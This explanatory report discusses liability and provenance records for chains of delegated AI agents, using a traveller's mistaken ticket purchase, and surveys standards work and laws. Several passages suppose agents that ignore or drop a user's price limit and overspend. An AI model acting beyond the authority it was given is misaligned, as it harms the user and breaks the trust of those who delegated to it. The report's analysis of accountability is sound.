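Some benchmark answers depend on a judgment about duty. If one agent invents a fact and the agent assigned to check it misses the error, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered. By that rule, fault in the second version of Ana's case depends on whether B's agent was supposed to ask for a missing price limit. If that duty is recorded anywhere, it is in B's agreement with A.

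Causal responsibility concerns whose action changed the outcome. Contractual responsibility concerns who broke a promise, and legal responsibility concerns who is liable under the law, whatever the companies agreed. Different parties can bear each kind. If B misread the request, B caused the purchase, but Ana's only contract may be with A. A might have to refund her and then claim the money from B. C might owe nothing, because it sold B the ticket that B's account ordered.

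A provenance record supports the contractual claim by showing what each party sent, accepted and did, but it can't show what they promised. For that, the investigator needs the terms in force at the time, including any clause that excludes liability for a partner's mistakes. Consumer law may make such a clause invalid.

In many civil cases, the claimant must also show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's mistake. Suppose correcting a message prevents the purchase in six out of ten replays. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so it may be below half. Even 60 out of 100 would leave a range of about 50% to 70%.

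Three main candidates should be considered when deciding who is responsible for a delegated act. The software isn't one of them, because it has no money and courts don't generally treat it as a person.

**The principal.** Ana chose to delegate and would have benefited. Sellers also need to know that a customer can't disown every purchase that turns out badly. The law on human representatives usually binds people to what their representative does within the authority they gave, and sometimes to authority they led others to believe in. By that standard, Ana would have to accept a 290-euro ticket at an inconvenient hour. The case for making her pay 1,140 euros is much weaker, because she set a limit and gave C no reason to think otherwise. The key evidence is the delegation record, along with a record of which limits C received.

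The operators, A and B, chose the models, wrote the standing instructions and decided which purchases needed approval. They could have added a price check, and they can insure themselves more easily than Ana can. Holding them responsible seems the strongest position for her case in both versions, because she could neither see nor correct what happened between the two companies. A and B would still have to divide the loss, and B will object that it can't inspect a model another company built. Records of configurations, approvals and safeguards would show what each operator controlled and whether it used that control. Legal duties to keep logs can make this evidence available, but they don't decide who pays.

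The developer of the model or agent software may be the only party able to fix a fault that affects thousands of operators. But the developer may know nothing about Ana's task, and B's instructions may have caused the mistake. One complete record gives little evidence of whether the software or the instructions were at fault. Replaying the task with B's instructions and a different model would help, as would records from other operators of the same model. If the same version ignored price limits at forty unrelated companies, B's instructions would be an unlikely cause.

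## Standards bodies and laws

To settle Ana's complaint, an investigator needs compatible records from three companies. The companies could agree on a common form through a standards body, or a legislature could impose one. Several standards groups have started work on parts of the problem, but proposals for a common record are still at an early stage.

### From draft to standard

Most of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, IETF working documents that anyone may submit. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026) describes how a hosted agent could get access to another company's systems. Its co-authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the draft carries a notice that the IETF does not endorse it and that it has no formal standing. An individual draft like this one expires after about six months unless its authors renew it.

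When an IETF working group adopts a draft, it takes control of the text and may change it heavily. The IETF's steering group can later approve the result for publication as an RFC. Some RFCs are standards and others only provide information, and companies decide whether to use either kind. Discussion in the OAuth working group doesn't make a proposal an accepted standard, as Flanagan points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026).

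| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Tokens that list earlier actors | Standard since 2020 |
| SCITT architecture | Transparency logs | Standard since June 2026 |
| SCITT Reference APIs | Submitting statements to those logs | Working-group draft in May 2026 |
| AI Identity Management System | Login and permissions for agents | Adopted by a working group |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Audit records for delegation | Individual draft, expires 11 March 2027 |
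| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | Sessions between users and agents | Individual draft in May 2026 |
| Cross-Organizational Delegation | Requirements for authority that crosses companies | Individual draft |

The two finished standards can carry or protect evidence of a delegation, but the documents that specify what the evidence should contain are at a much earlier stage. Kühlewind and Birkholz intend their draft to be informational, so it would not become a standard even if the IETF published it.

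### AUDIT and agentproto

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May request to the IETF for a session on forming a working group. The group would define a common model for audit records and a way to pass the necessary context from one company to the next. The request lists many existing tools the group could adapt, including OAuth, transparency logs and remote attestation, and only one entirely new item, the data model for the records.

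A message in the IETF's *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026) quotes an early criticism from Thomas Fossati, who saw "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups. The IETF declined the Kühlewind request on 6 July. The request's public history gives no reason, so overlap is only a plausible explanation.

AUDIT got a session at the next IETF meeting, in San Francisco in November. The agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and ten minutes for questions to the attendees. Speakers were not allowed to present their own draft solutions. The examples on the agenda came from end users, companies that set up cloud services, and people who need to audit speech and text. A session like this can only test support, and the steering group has to approve a charter to create a working group.

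The IETF had meanwhile approved a July session for a different proposal, agentproto, according to the history in Krishnan's *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026). Its backers want a protocol that keeps track of a long interaction among several agents, so that a traveller could cancel a hotel but keep the flight. The proposal leaves agents' identity and authorization to other groups, according to the IETF slides for the session. Participants voted in Vienna on 23 July, and the results are in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

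| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
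| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

About three in five people who answered the scope question rejected the proposed scope, but nearly three in four wanted a group with this charter. People opposed the scope for different reasons. Stephen Farrell wanted a smaller scope, while Altanai Bisht wanted to add signals that would help applications audit agents and detect misuse. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the presenters, warned against reading the question "is it correct" as "is it complete".

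The votes were not binding. The chairs agreed to reopen the scope and to continue the discussion by email, where the IETF confirms consensus. Charles Eckel, the IETF official responsible for the session, confirmed that there would be a new mailing list and invited changes to the charter. A contributor from the Model Context Protocol had already proposed a change.

Agentproto could still help with provenance. Brian Trammell suggested standardizing an identifier, similar to the label trip-81, and simple rules for how agents pass it along. He noted that programs already use such trace identifiers inside closed systems, but that the method doesn't work in open ones. Another participant, Naveed Ihsanullah, asked who would identify an agent's owner after its session had ended and its credentials had expired. Without a lasting owner, a log could lead to an agent for which nobody accepts responsibility.

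(The minutes contain a small provenance record of their own. Co-chair Orie Steele compiled the draft with Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.8 from human notes, the chat and the slides, and the chairs are responsible for the final version.)

### NIST, W3C and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents in February 2026. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's next step is a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which shows how organisations can combine existing products and standards. The project was still being planned as of November. By then, NIST had also begun a series of posts on agent identity, the second of which was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth,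 2026).

The project description covers how to identify agents, authenticate them and authorize what they do, but it doesn't mention a common record of what they did. A demonstration could still help with records, because engineers would see which details survive when a request passes through several vendors' products. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, though government purchasers and regulators often refer to it.

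W3C has not updated PROV for agents. Its AI Agent Protocol Community Group, founded in 2025, works on how agents find, identify and message each other. Anyone can join a community group, and its reports are not W3C standards.

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is developing a cryptographic way for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites. This method could have supplied the signed label missing from the false tip in Philadelphia.

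The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two relevant projects. ISO 22144 would make C2PA's format an international standard. Governments could then cite a stable text, but it might soon be out of date, since C2PA published two new versions in the first four months of 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging functions for AI systems and an information model for recorded events. European standards bodies planned to use it to support the EU AI Act. It could make one company's logs easier to read, but logs from several companies would still need a shared task label and evidence of delegated authority.

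### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI that is a safety component in certain products. Buying a plane ticket is not on the list, so the duties would not help Ana.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

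Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose. Article 26 gives the same duty to the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Each has to keep only the logs under its control, for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Under the new dates, no company has to keep these logs yet.

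### Testing the logging duties on a chain

Suppose an employer asks its agent to fill a vacancy. The agent delegates the shortlist to a recruitment agency's agent, which calls another company's tool to score the applications. The tool wrongly rejects an applicant, Cleo, who complains.

The scoring tool would normally be high-risk, so its provider must build in logging. The agency uses the tool, so it must keep whatever logs it controls. The employer's position is less clear, because if its agent only passes applications on, the employer might argue that the agent performs a "narrow procedural task", which the Act can exempt. That argument fails if the agent profiles the applicants. If the argument succeeds, the records the Act requires may omit the first hand-over.

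Even if all three companies have to keep logs, the Act leaves several gaps.

| What an investigator would need | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| A label that connects the three logs | No requirement |
| The limits the employer set | Only if they count as relevant events in some company's log |
| Proof that nobody changed the logs | No requirement for signatures or hashes |
| Logs that still exist | At least six months, so a complaint after eight months may be too late |
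| Access to all the logs | Authorities can request logs from the provider, to the extent it controls them |
| An explanation for Cleo | In many high-risk cases, the deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision |

Article 25 of the EU AI Act could fill some of these gaps. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That agreement could require shared labels and matching logs. But an agent may choose a new tool halfway through a task, before the provider has an agreement with that tool's supplier.

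So the Act's logging duties can apply separately to several companies in a delegation chain, but they don't require the companies to record the chain itself.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may also give companies a reason to keep better records. It covers software, and EU countries must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence to someone with a plausible claim, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. People can claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for the price of an unwanted ticket.

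### Laws on marking generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. This has applied since 2 August 2026, although an agreement in May gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The Act doesn't prescribe C2PA or any other format, and it exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the material.

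B's agent wrote Ana's trip summary, so the agent's provider would have to ensure that it carried a mark. The mark would not need to identify Ana, the permission she gave or the company that dropped her conditions. Article 50 also requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. C's booking tool is not a person, so the airline would not have learned through this rule that an agent was buying the ticket.

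California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, after an amendment delayed it by seven months. It covers generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must embed their name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier in the images, video and audio their systems make. They must also offer a free tool for detecting content their systems made. From 2027, large online platforms must show users the available provenance data, and from 2028, new cameras must include an option to embed such data.

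The fields California requires would fit well in an agent's record, but the law applies them to media files and excludes text. It wouldn't cover Ana's trip summary, which is text, or a booking request, which is not a media file.

China comes closest to a mandatory schema. Since September 2025, its rules have required providers to put hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. A national standard fixes the fields, which include separate entries for the company that produced a file and the company that distributed it. This shows that a government can impose common field names on a large industry. However, the fields don't record who authorized an agent to act.

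### One mandatory schema now, or later?

One argument for a mandate is that some companies have little incentive to keep provenance records. In Ana's dispute, B may be at fault, so it has little reason to produce a clear record. C gains nothing from storing a label that mostly helps other companies' customers. A voluntary standard would probably work best among companies that already cooperate, and a law could bind the others.

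Several people involved in the standards work support parts of this case, but they argue for common technical standards rather than a legal mandate. Kühlewind's request is based on the missing links between different organisations' logs. At the agentproto session, Suhas Nandakumar complained that dozens of agent frameworks each use their own method of communication, so developers have to write custom connections between them. Connecting every pair of 50 incompatible systems would take 1,225 connections, compared with 50 if they used a common format.

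*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes liability as perhaps the strongest reason to identify agents, giving the example of an agent that exceeds a travel budget. But it also warns that a record of someone's instructions could reveal private details, such as that they need a flight suitable for a medical condition and want to attend a job interview without their employer knowing. Such details would be easier to combine if every company had to use the same identifiers.

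Others at the agentproto session wanted more evidence before the IETF standardized anything. Farrell worried that nobody had shown how to pass complicated authorization information between agents safely, and suggested waiting for a working example. Grace Rachmany thought what others called fragmentation might be early experimentation. Eliot Lear warned that an earlier IETF framework had arguably never been used.

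The technology also changes quickly. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol removed its session identifier. If a law passed that spring had required companies to log that identifier, it would have been out of date by summer. Names are not settled either. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two unrelated proposals for authorizing agents that were both called AAuth.

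These objections are strong reasons not to fix a detailed schema yet, but they are weaker reasons to let companies keep no usable record. A law could require any company whose agent spends a customer's money to keep the authority it received, the exact purchase and a reference to the request that led to it. The company would have to keep these for perhaps two years, in any documented format. B would then have to keep A's message and the booking, whatever names its software used for them. Investigators would still have to translate between formats, and legislators would have to decide which actions besides purchases matter enough to include.
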